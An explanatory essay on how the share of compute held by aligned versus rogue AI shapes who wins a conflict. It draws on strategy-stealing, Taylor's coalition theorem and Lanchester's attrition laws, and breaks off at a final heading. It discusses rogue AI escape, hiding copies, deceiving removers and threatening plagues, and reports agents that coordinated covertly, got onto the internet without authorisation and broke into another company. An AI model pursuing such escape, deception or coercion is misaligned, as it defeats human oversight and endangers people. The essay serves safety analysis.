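# How the share of compute held by aligned and misaligned AI affects who wins a conflict

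## The question: who holds the compute, and what counts as winning

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, so whoever controls the chips controls how many AI systems run and what they work on. AI safety researchers worry that some future systems will act against the people who built them, while others would presumably go on working for people. Each side would then hold part of the world's computing power. It is an open question whether the side with more chips would win, by how much, and whether a side with very few would have any chance.

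People disagree widely about how much the share of compute matters. The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes two views. One is that AI systems working for humans can fight as hard as those that don't, so the conflict "should just be a numbers game". The other is that a single AI far more intelligent than any human is enough to end human control, however few computers it runs on. The essay also describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which an AI openly turned on the players. They shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. Afterwards the players largely agreed that it would probably find some way to expand. This is only their opinion about a game, and it is hard to interpret because they had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed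 with the escaped one. The few computers it was hiding on, though a tiny part of the world's chips, may therefore have been a large part of those still running capable AI.

### Compute, and why chips can stand for workers

Compute is the computing power available to train or run AI systems. Training produces an AI model by adjusting it to fit large amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both consist mostly of calculations that a machine can do in parallel, which is why specialised AI chips handle them far more effectively than the ordinary processors that run everyday software, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Most computers therefore add little to the world's total compute.

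AI chips differ in power, so analysts need a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the rated performance of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, calculates H100e in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Developers now widely use 8-bit precision for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the chip's specifications. For example, when a model processes a long text, how fast the chip can fetch data from memory often limits it more than how fast the chip can calculate.

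A stock of chips can be converted into a number of AI workers. An AI worker is one running copy of an AI model doing a task, counted as a human worker would be. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows how to estimate the number. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a given model a roughly known number of operations. Dividing the operations the chips perform in a day by the operations per token gives tokens per day. Dividing that by the tokens the model needs to do one person's daily work gives the number of workers. If the model and efficiency stay the same, doubling the chips doubles the number of workers.

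Some theorists build this into their definitions. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which each kind of work takes a certain amount of compute, and artificial general intelligence is the ability to turn compute into any work that people do. The value of human skill can then be measured by the compute needed to replace it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed quantity of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so the size of the AI population is a measure of compute.

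Converting compute into a number of workers has limits. Better software reduces the compute needed for the same work, so two sides with equal chips may have unequal workforces. Epoch AI's count covers only the tasks that AI can already do. Some work is also physical, and Restrepo accounts for this by assuming that computers can control machines where necessary and by using "compute" to mean a bundle of computing power and energy. That is reasonable for an economy at peace, but a rogue AI that controls a data centre may have no robots, factories or power station. Even so, a large number of AI systems could be dangerous without being smarter than humans. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and hold more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated.

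### Aligned, misaligned and rogue

An AI system is aligned when it acts as the humans responsible for it intend. An aligned system may still do bad things, since those humans may intend them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "misaligned" for imperfectly aligned systems whose objectives fail to reflect the constraints that humans intended. This broad category includes systems that may do ordinary work on their developers' servers for years, perhaps because the fault in their objectives never affects their behavior or because the developer would catch them if they misbehaved.

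A rogue system is a misaligned system that acts against human intentions and outside human control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), similarly defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that partly fits this definition. OpenAI had assigned a large group of AI agents to computer-security tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside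 their operators' infrastructure and form persistent networks that are difficult to contain.

The aligned side consists of the AI systems that act as intended and the humans responsible for them. The rogue side consists of the misaligned systems that act against human intentions and outside human control. A side's compute share is the fraction of all usable compute that it controls. Control can differ from ownership, as it already does in ordinary business. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* tracks the compute that developers use separately from the compute that they own. If a rogue AI hijacks a company's data centre, the company still legally owns the chips, but they count towards the rogue share.

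Chips running a misaligned model count toward the aligned side's compute until the model stops obeying, so compute shares can change suddenly. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* contrasts a single instance going rogue with all the copies of a model doing so together after a period of secret planning. The single instance starts with a tiny fraction of the world's compute, while the coordinated copies start with all the compute the model was running on, minus whatever humans manage to switch off.

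Lo and Zhao's "aligned share" is the fraction of AI instances that spend some of their resources on a service to humans rather than putting everything into their own replication. This differs from the share of compute held by aligned AI. An instance that only replicates may still be under someone's control.

Suppose the rogue side controls 1% of the world's usable compute, the aligned side controls the other 99%, and both run equally capable models with equal efficiency. One in every hundred AI workers is then rogue. The danger to the aligned AIs and their humans depends partly on what counts as losing.

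### Four ways a conflict could end

Writers on this subject often merge four quite different outcomes. The most complete is elimination. If the rogue side achieves it, humans are dead or permanently powerless, and the AI systems that worked for them no longer run. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on whether one advanced AI or many will shape the future, describe something similar when they define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers another actor if that actor has not mounted a defence. For the aligned side, elimination means finding and deleting every copy of the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher calls this threat neutralisation and explains why it may be difficult. The AI might install dormant copies on scattered devices, deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it, or restart itself once emergency measures ease.

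Containment is a less demanding goal, in which the rogue AI survives but cannot operate freely or grow. Gruetzemacher would pursue it by targeting what an AI needs to function at global scale (data centres, networks, power, production and robots). In that framework containment is only a stage, because lifting the measures while the AI still exists would bring back the original threat.

A conflict might also end with both sides surviving, or the sides might never fully enter one. Each side then keeps a share of influence over the long-run future in proportion to the resources it started with. If a rogue side with 1% of compute ends up with 1% of long-run influence, humans lose something but keep most of what they could have hoped for.

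A rogue AI might do irreversible damage even if it loses, for example by killing a large part of humanity first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* discusses a five-level scale of severity for loss of control, in which the third and fourth levels differ in whether people could still reverse the situation. An aligned side could also do itself irreversible damage while containing the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of containment measures includes shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, with catastrophic collateral harm accepted to prevent something worse.

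The same 1% may be enough for one of these goals and far too little for another. Avoiding elimination takes only one surviving copy, which needs very little compute. Escaping containment is harder, since the rogue side must acquire more chips, power or machines while a much larger opponent tries to stop it. Doing irreversible damage may take only one successful attack, and in some fields the attacker has a physical advantage. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Eliminating humanity looks like the hardest of the four, at least without surprise, because the rogue side has to succeed nearly everywhere against a workforce ninety-nine times the size of its own. Similarly, the aligned side's 99% might be more than enough to contain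 the rogue AI but not enough to eliminate it, because that would require searching every device on Earth.

### Three curves

A graph can show how the rogue side's success depends on its share of compute, with the share running from none to all along the bottom and success up the side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a class of conflict models works this way, calculating a result from quantities such as troop numbers. Most beliefs about how compute affects success fit one of three shapes of curve.

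If success is proportional to compute, a rogue side with 1% of the compute gets 1% of the success. That could mean 1% of long-run influence or a 1% chance of taking everything. The average is the same, but people would live through very different outcomes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which only 10% of advanced AI systems are aligned. If a single AI comes to dominate, there is a 10% chance that it is on humanity's side. If a large population of AI systems persists, about a tenth of them advocate for humanity, and humans may survive as members of some coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, though they grant that long wars among AI systems could cause human civilian casualties.

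On a steep S-curve, a side's chance of winning barely rises at low shares of compute, climbs sharply around 50%, and levels off at high shares. A rogue side with 1% of the compute would have almost no chance, and doubling its share to 2% would barely help, but going from 45% to 55% would take it from probably losing to probably winning. This is reassuring only while the aligned side has more compute. If every copy of a popular model went rogue at the same time and took 60% of the world's compute, the humans left with 40% would have much less than a 40% chance of winning.

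The remaining curve starts at the bottom, because an AI with no compute cannot run, but it rises steeply once the rogue side has enough chips to keep a few capable copies running out of reach. It has nearly levelled off by 1%, so a rogue side with 1% of the world's compute would do about as well as one with 20%.

These differences affect which precautions are worth paying for. If a government could cut the rogue share from 2% to 1%, it would halve the problem under the straight line. Under the S-curve, it would be spending money on a threat that was already negligible. Under the curve that is high near zero, the cut would achieve almost nothing, because the gains come only from tracking down the last few machines.

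The curve relating compute share to success can differ for each of the four outcomes. Someone could consistently think that a rogue side with 1% of compute would almost certainly fail to eliminate humanity, would end up with about 1% of long-run influence if the two sides reached an agreement, and would have a good chance of doing irreversible damage if they did not. People who seem to disagree about how much compute matters may only have different outcomes in mind.

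A compute share also describes only one moment, and timing can matter as much. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model, the result depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker. Computing power affects the result only by changing those times. A rogue side that builds up its 1% unnoticed for six months is in a better position than one that defenders have watched from the first hour.

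Four views about compute share recur in the debate. The first is that influence stays in proportion to resources. It rests on a premise put forward in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that humans could use an analogue of any plan open to an equally resourced rogue AI. The second is that the larger side wins by more than its share, as in the mathematical laws of attrition that military theorists apply to battles. The third is that a very small rogue share can be enough, because a sufficiently capable AI needs only somewhere to run and one good opening. The fourth is that effort matters more than share. This idea comes from economists' models of contests, in which a poor side that puts all its resources into fighting can hold its own against a rich side that does not.

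The straight line represents the view that influence is proportional to compute, the S-curve the view that the larger side gets an extra advantage, and the curve that is high near zero the view that a tiny share is enough. The view about effort has no curve of its own, because it changes the horizontal axis from compute held to compute committed to the conflict. If the aligned side holds 99% of the world's compute but commits only one chip in a hundred and keeps the rest on ordinary business, it brings 0.99% of the world's compute to the fight, slightly less than a rogue side that holds the other 1% and commits all of it.

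## The view that influence stays in proportion to resources

The simplest of the four views is that each side ends up with about the share of influence it started with. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. On average, humans can then hope to decide what happens to at least 99% of the universe's resources. To see why, suppose the humans, with AI systems working for them, split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI and the same ability to turn them into influence. The unaligned AI is then one of 100 equal competitors, so by symmetry it should expect a hundredth of the influence, which leaves the rest for humans.

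This works only under the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of influence. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians use "strategy stealing" to prove that the second player in certain board games has no guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same winning strategy. Such a proof doesn't require either player to copy the other's moves. Christiano made the same point in a reply to comments on the essay, explaining that the aligned AI uses the same procedure as the unaligned AI to find a good plan, rather than watching and imitating it. The argument can therefore hold even if a rogue AI keeps its plans secret.

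### Taylor's theorem

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a version of it. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed prize among them. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. They may also depend on some fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that swapping two players' actions swaps their shares.

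Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how the other players choose their actions. Taylor proves that it can guarantee itself at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition does this by dividing itself into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing side, perhaps with some players left over. Each group chooses its actions at random in the same way as the opponents, but independently of the other groups. The opponents and the k − 1 groups are then in identical positions, so they expect equal shares. Those shares can't add up to more than the whole prize, so the opponents get at most 1/k of it on average. For example, with k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can guarantee itself an average of at least 99% of the prize.

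For smaller majorities the guarantee can fall short of proportional. It rises in steps from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, so a coalition with 60% of the players can count on only half the prize. A game with five players shows that no better proof could close this gap. Each player starts with a dollar and picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group shares the money equally. If everyone picks the same colour, nobody pays. Two allies can hold the other three to half the money by picking different colours. The three then do best by splitting two and one, which leaves them with $2.50 of the $5.

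A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks one of k options and everyone who picked the most popular option shares the prize. A majority coalition can choose an option at random, keep it secret and have all its members pick it. With 1,000 options, the other players will rarely guess correctly, so the majority gets at least 99.9% of the prize on average. The theorem is therefore reassuring for humans only while the aligned side has a clear majority. If the rogue side held 60% of the world's compute, the theorem would guarantee that side half the prize and would not guarantee humans any share.

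Taylor considers whether spying would undermine the result, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. Spying would ruin the majority's plan in the guessing game, because that plan depends on a secret that every member knows. The proportional guarantee is less vulnerable to spying because each group within the majority only needs to keep a secret among as many players as the opposing side has.

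The theorem is harder to apply outside a game, because the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. "Copying an action" therefore has to mean copying a general method for turning circumstances into a plan. Taylor says it isn't obvious how to work out such a method from another agent's behaviour.

### Flexible influence

No rule fixes the size of the prize in the real world, so Christiano gives other reasons to expect something similar. He argues that the long-run future depends on what is physically possible and whose preferences have influence. Present decisions hardly change what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars, and reaching them a few decades earlier makes little difference over astronomical time. Groups with different preferences should also eventually bargain to avoid most waste, although Christiano admits that this isn't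 obvious. Apart from causing extinction, then, people today mostly affect the future by changing how much weight each set of preferences gets. Much of that weight comes from controlling resources, and plans to gain resources look easy to copy, since an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and keep the returns.

Humans who did this would be gathering what Christiano calls flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need resources that will be useful for many purposes, whereas an AI that only wants to make paperclips already knows what it would do with its resources. The assumption implies that keeping their options open doesn't put humans at a serious disadvantage.

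Some strategies depend on how many others share one's values. For example, a group might gain influence by working mainly with people who want the same things. A majority that does this will find more partners than a minority will, so Christiano concludes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but a minority can't copy a majority's.

Christiano notes that a large coalition of humans can also stop a minority from doing something bad. The researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the essay in a comment, gives the example of coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. The symmetry argument leaves out this option because the 99 human groups in it act separately. If the argument's premises hold, the majority therefore has at least proportional influence.

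Those premises are demanding. Both sides must be equally capable per unit of resource, an AI's goals must make no difference to how much it can acquire, and there must be no easy way to destroy what others hold, because otherwise one side could gain by threatening to do so. Christiano lists eleven ways in which strategy stealing could fail and concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. Most readers who answered a poll attached to the essay doubted this. The median of their 23 probabilities was 28%, and only four were above 50%.

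### Whether both sides are equally capable

Christiano considers the difficulty of alignment the most important reason the assumption could fail. If developers can build very capable AI but can't make it pursue human aims, then the rogue side has a good strategy that humans can't use, which is to "build a really smart AI". In a less drastic case, aligned AI may exist but cost more to build or get less done. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this sort of disadvantage an alignment tax. It may arise because good outcomes are hard to measure, whereas developers can easily train an AI to maximise something like clicks.

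A moderate alignment tax, meaning the productivity lost by keeping AI aligned, would matter little to an aligned side with 99% of the compute. A side's effective share is its share of compute, adjusted for how much useful work each side gets per chip. If aligned AI workers got half as much done per chip as rogue ones, a rogue side with 1% of the compute would have an effective share of about 2%. Rogue workers would have to get 99 times as much done per chip as aligned ones for the two sides to be equal.

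Wei Dai, who has long taken part in debates about alignment, worries about a disadvantage that more chips might not fix. Many alignment proposals aim for AI that is corrigible, meaning roughly that people can correct it and stay in control. If such an AI defers to its user's mistakes, it will do worse than an AI that pursues its own goals with superhuman planning. The user might not realise that some resource is valuable, such as a technology that takes many years to develop. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the opponent is getting into better positions, but can only respond by handing every decision to an AI that plays to win.

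Christiano replied that the user could give a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as "make me money, and make sure I remain in control of the company and its profits", which leaves the planning to the AI. He argued that if the user expects the resources that other agents are gathering to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering those instead. Dai was not satisfied, and the exchange ended without agreement.

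Christiano's reply seems right for users who are willing to delegate nearly everything. It is less convincing for a government during a conflict, which would probably want officials to approve an attack on a data centre in another country, while a rogue AI would not have to wait for approval. Still, the aligned side can choose to reduce this delay by delegating more, and people who are losing to a rogue AI might become much more willing to do so.

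The aligned side may also be worse at working together. Christiano suggests that AI systems could have goals that are easier to state precisely, which would help them agree on a compromise and pool their resources. If they held 1% of all resources, they might gain a lot from operating on a large scale while humans failed to form 99 equally efficient coalitions with the rest. Christiano thinks humans have reasonable remedies, such as dividing up what a coalition produces, voting on how to use it, or holding lotteries that concentrate influence in the winner's hands. Dai is less confident that coordination will become easy. But with only 1%, the rogue side's efficiency gains would have to be very large to outweigh the difference in resources.

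### Whether goals affect what an AI can acquire

People want things other than influence over the distant future. Christiano notes that if humans spend only a tenth of their resources on such influence and the unaligned AI spends everything, the AI might get about 10% of the influence from 1% of the resources. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might partly offset by taxing savers. Dai objects that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of what the universe has to offer.

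Carlsmith asks the more fundamental question of whether good values can compete even when aligned AI works as well as any other kind. The talk's main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser would save most of a galaxy to make paperclips, whereas a locust might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Humans who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could copy this strategy only by destroying the galaxy they were competing for.

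Humans could not solve the problem by making a deal either. If humans and a paperclip maximiser were wasting resources in a race, both would benefit from agreeing to slow down, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn the resources. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons but have difficulty trusting each other.

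Other differences in values could matter much sooner. Carlsmith mentions agents willing to lie and steal, agents that don't care whether their successors share their values, and agents that act without reflecting. Any of these traits could help a rogue AI in a conflict over computer chips. For example, it could run on stolen computers while a law-abiding company waited for chips it had ordered.

Carlsmith admits to cheating a little by choosing a rival that makes the assumption fail. It would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over humanity's, but a rival with such values may never appear. The locust example also depends on uncertain facts about space travel and war. One reader of the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that space favours defenders, in which case slower civilisations could keep whatever they reached. The obvious remedy is to stop locust-like agents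 from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but finds it frightening because of how much central control it might require.

Competition could favour rogue AI even if nobody designs an AI with strange values. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Giving resources to humans slows a variant's spread, so alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises misaligned variants. For example, developers might retire them or customers might stop using them. If the ratio of rogue to aligned AI grew by 10% a year, a rogue side that started with 1% of the total would have half after about 48 years.

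Aligned AI could avoid this disadvantage by reinvesting everything now and giving people the proceeds later, which is roughly what gathering flexible influence means. But people need food and housing in the meantime, and most would want some of the benefits of AI during their lifetimes. With a 99% share, they could sustain this spending for a while, particularly if they removed rogue systems as they found them.

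### Destruction and threats

Taylor's theorem assumes that the players divide a prize of fixed size, but a war can destroy almost all of the world's value. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay that this undermines the symmetry argument. The sides may also have very different amounts to lose. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that an unaligned AI could start wars, spread pandemics or cause food shortages, and that humans could not simply do the same in return, because they would be destroying the people and places they were trying to protect.

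Christiano acknowledges that aligned AI probably has to keep humans alive, both because humans want to live and because they need time to work out what else they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. Christiano adds that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complex infrastructure. Humans could threaten a rogue AI's power supply, for instance, although they often need the same power stations.

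A threat could work even if nobody carried it out. Christiano imagines a world in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99% can't copy this strategy because they don't want the world destroyed. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being a big deal.

A simple game shows how a cautious side can lose to a reckless one when the two are equally strong. Only one side can win, and each values its own victory at 3 and the destruction of both sides at 0. If its rival wins, the cautious side still gets 2, because the world survives, while the reckless side gets 0. The cautious side moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If the cautious side waits, the reckless side gets the same choice, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance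 of winning.

The reckless side would attack if it got the chance, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and waiting is worth only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the cautious side, while attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders. Nothing is destroyed, and the reckless side wins everything despite having no more power than its rival. The result depends on the numbers. If the cautious side valued its rival's victory at 1, it would attack instead, and many people would value a rogue AI's victory at close to nothing.

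Mohseni also finds that bargaining outcomes depend on how much damage each side can do. He models humans on one side and all AI on the other, and examines when a deal can leave humans better off than they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about humans and no longer needs anything from them, such a deal is possible only if the fraction of the AI's output that humans can credibly threaten to destroy exceeds the fraction of all resources they need to live as well as before. If new technology made resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans would need a tenth of all resources, so they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

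Unlike an AI population that needs nothing from humans, a rogue side with 1% of compute may have no power stations or factories. If the majority knows where the rogue side's computers are, it may be able to switch them off before the rogue side can carry out a threat. For a threat to work, the rogue side would need a weapon that could still be used after its defeat, such as a hidden stock of pathogens that someone has agreed to release.

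### An opponent nobody knows about

Several readers of Christiano's essay have objected that the first attack may decide the conflict. One compared Christiano's assumption to a gunfighter's plan to copy a faster opponent. By the time the slower gunfighter sees that shooting first wins, it is too late to do it. Taken literally, the comparison misrepresents the assumption, which requires humans to have had an equally good option from the start, such as deciding to shoot first themselves.

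But a side can only strike first if it knows it has an enemy. A rogue AI would know that humans exist and roughly what they control, while humans might not know that a rogue AI had escaped. Aligned AI can use the same procedure to find plans, as Christiano points out, but the procedure would need information that only the rogue side has. Humans can't offset this disadvantage by hiding too, since they live in cities and depend on farms. They could search continuously for escaped AI systems and prepare defences that work against an unknown attacker, but this would mean spending resources on protection against a threat that may not exist.

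The objection is strongest if a single surprise attack can kill or disempower nearly everyone. If the attack leaves most of the aligned side's data centres and people intact, the rogue side will have revealed itself to an opponent with far more resources. The rogue side would also have difficulty growing quickly in secret, since acquiring large numbers of chips tends to attract attention.

### Using proportionality as a benchmark

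The proportional view is useful even to people who reject its premises, because they can use it as a baseline for explaining what gives one side an advantage. Suppose someone believes that a rogue side with 1% of compute has a 30% chance of winning. If chances were proportional to compute, the rogue side's odds would be 1 to 99. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, which are about 42 times better, and the person needs to explain the difference. The aligned side might commit only a tenth of its compute to the conflict, and rogue AI workers might get four times as much done per chip. Together, these would make the rogue side's odds 40 times better and give it a 29% chance.

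If both sides would be equally productive and equally committed, any advantage has to come from elsewhere. The main candidates are destruction and surprise, which are hard to include in a calculation of this kind. A forecaster who relies on them should explain what the rogue AI could destroy, why humans couldn't deter or survive the attack, and how the AI would stay hidden while it prepared. Likewise, a forecaster who puts the rogue side's chance far below 1% needs to explain how the owners of the other 99% would find the rogue AI and cooperate to shut it down.

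## The view that the larger side wins by more than its share: Lanchester's attrition laws

If influence stays in proportion to resources, a rogue side with 1% of the compute ends up with about 1% of the influence. Some people expect it to get much less, because the AI systems on the other side could cooperate to shut it down.

The idea that many good AIs would beat a bad one helped shape OpenAI. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They preferred many, expecting independent AIs to work together to stop bad ones, as people do with criminals. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Altman predicted that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, according to a remark quoted by Elektor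 Magazine. He thought this far more likely than one AI becoming a billion times more powerful than everything else.

Yann LeCun has defended the view most persistently. In a 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, summed it up as "my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, good AIs would take down a badly behaved one, whether it was built by accident or on purpose, as police or armies do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he predicts gradual progress, with many groups building AI and some of them making it safe. He also doubts that bad people will have better technology than good people, because breakthroughs spread fast. Other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. Even a very persuasive AI, he argues, would mostly be talking to people's AI assistants, which would be about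 as smart and would filter it out like spam.

LeCun made a bolder claim in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that a machine designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligent machine would "win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. If he is right, the good side wouldn't need a majority of the compute. But a specialised machine has the advantage only within its speciality, and a rogue AI could choose a kind of attack that the machine's designers hadn't thought of.

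The neuroscientist Tony Zador, on LeCun's side of the debate, suggested that people could build "protector robots" whose only aim is to stop other robots from killing humans. The AI researcher Stuart Russell found this terrifying. His colleague in the field Yoshua Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could turn out to be misaligned too. LeCun replied that they would be like police with authority only over AI systems. But a misaligned protector might ignore that limit, so his reply doesn't answer Bengio's point. If developers train the protectors in the same way as the AI that went rogue, both may have the same fault, and the aligned majority may be much smaller than it looks.

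TIME's interviewer also objected that police and armies usually win because they have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. But his argument doesn't require a monopoly, because if good and bad actors have similar technology, the good side can win by having more of it.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, reaches a similar conclusion. The commenter argues that to take control of the world, one AI would have to be better than the vast majority of humans and AIs, each of which can specialise in what it does best. One reply was that even an unspecialised AI might eventually surpass the most specialised humans. It would still have to deal with specialised AIs, though.

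These arguments are reasons to expect the majority to win, but they don't show how large the majority must be, or how much better each rogue AI would have to be to overcome it. Military theorists have a simple way to calculate this.

### Two kinds of fighting

Around the time of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian named Osipov independently worked out equations for how two armies wear each other down. Let A and R be the numbers of aligned and rogue units still fighting, where a unit could be a soldier, an aircraft or an AI worker. Let a and r be the effectiveness of each aligned and rogue unit, meaning how fast it destroys enemies. The equations assume that no reinforcements arrive and nobody retreats.

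Suppose every unit can see and shoot at every enemy. Each unit then destroys enemies at a steady rate, so a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −aA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes over time, and the minus sign means that it is falling. To find out who wins, multiply the first equation by aA and the second by rR. Both right-hand sides become −arAR, so aA(dA/dt) = rR(dR/dt). This means that the quantity

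aA² − rR²

stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, A can't reach zero before R does, so the aligned side wins. Each side's strength is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number, which is why this is known as the square law.

Numbers matter so much because the bigger side fires more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Suppose 1,000 rifles face 200 machine guns, each with the firepower of 25 rifles. The machine guns have five times as much firepower in total. But five rifles can aim at each machine gun, so each gun lasts only a fifth as long as it would in a force of 1,000, and the two sides are exactly matched.

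Now suppose that neither side can see the other, and each fires into the area where it believes the enemy to be. A shot is more likely to hit something when more enemies are there, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −rAR

dR/dt = −aAR

The symbols a and r now measure how fast one unit destroys enemies for each enemy present. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by r makes the right-hand sides equal again, so this time the quantity that stays the same is

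aA − rR

Strength is now effectiveness times numbers, rather than effectiveness times numbers squared, which is called the linear law. It also applies when units fight one-on-one, for instance in a narrow pass where the larger army's extra soldiers can replace the fallen but can't join others in attacking the same enemy.

Many ways of fighting over computers resemble one of these cases. If defenders know which data centre a rogue AI is using, they can all work on cutting it off, which resembles concentrated fire. If they have to search millions of machines for hidden copies, the search is like firing into an area. A contest over a single server may be closer to a duel, since a thousand AI workers might not secure it much faster than ten.

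### What a 1% side would need

The two sides are evenly matched when the conserved quantity is zero. This happens under the linear law when each rogue unit is A/R times as effective as an aligned one, and under the square law when it is (A/R)² times as effective.

| Rogue share of units | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |
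| 10% | 9 times | 81 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |

The laws also differ in how many workers the winner loses. Suppose 99,000 aligned AI workers fight 1,000 equally effective rogue ones until every rogue worker is destroyed. Under the linear law, each side loses 1,000. Under the square law, the aligned side loses about five. The fight is also short under the square law, because each rogue worker faces 99 opponents. If one worker acting alone would need 100 days to destroy another, the fight would last about a day.

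The linear law gives the smaller side a much lower chance of winning than it would have if influence stayed in proportion to resources. Suppose three aligned units fight one rogue unit, with all four equally effective and losses happening at random. If the rogue side's chance of winning were proportional to its numbers, it would be 25%. Under the linear law, each loss is equally likely to fall on either side, so the rogue unit has to win three coin flips in a row, which gives it a 12.5% chance. Under the square law, the rogue unit has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring the first hit, then 1 in 3 for the second and 1 in 2 for the third, for a total chance of about 4%.

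Luck matters less when more units fight. With thirty aligned units against ten rogue ones, the rogue side's chance of winning would still be 25% if it were proportional to numbers, but the linear law puts it at only about 1 in 1,900. With many units, both laws therefore produce a steep S-curve when a side's chance of winning is plotted against its share of units. If the units are equally effective, the steep part is at a 50% share. If rogue units are nine times as effective, it moves to a 10% rogue share under the linear law and 25% under the square law.

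A forecaster who believes the attrition laws apply should therefore be quite confident about who wins, unless the two sides are close in strength or their strengths are hard to estimate. In an AI conflict, their strengths are likely to be hard to estimate, because nobody knows how effective a rogue AI worker would be compared with an aligned one. LeCun's claim that technology spreads quickly implies that the two would be similarly effective, in which case the side with more workers would win.

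### Jets, drones and the price of quality

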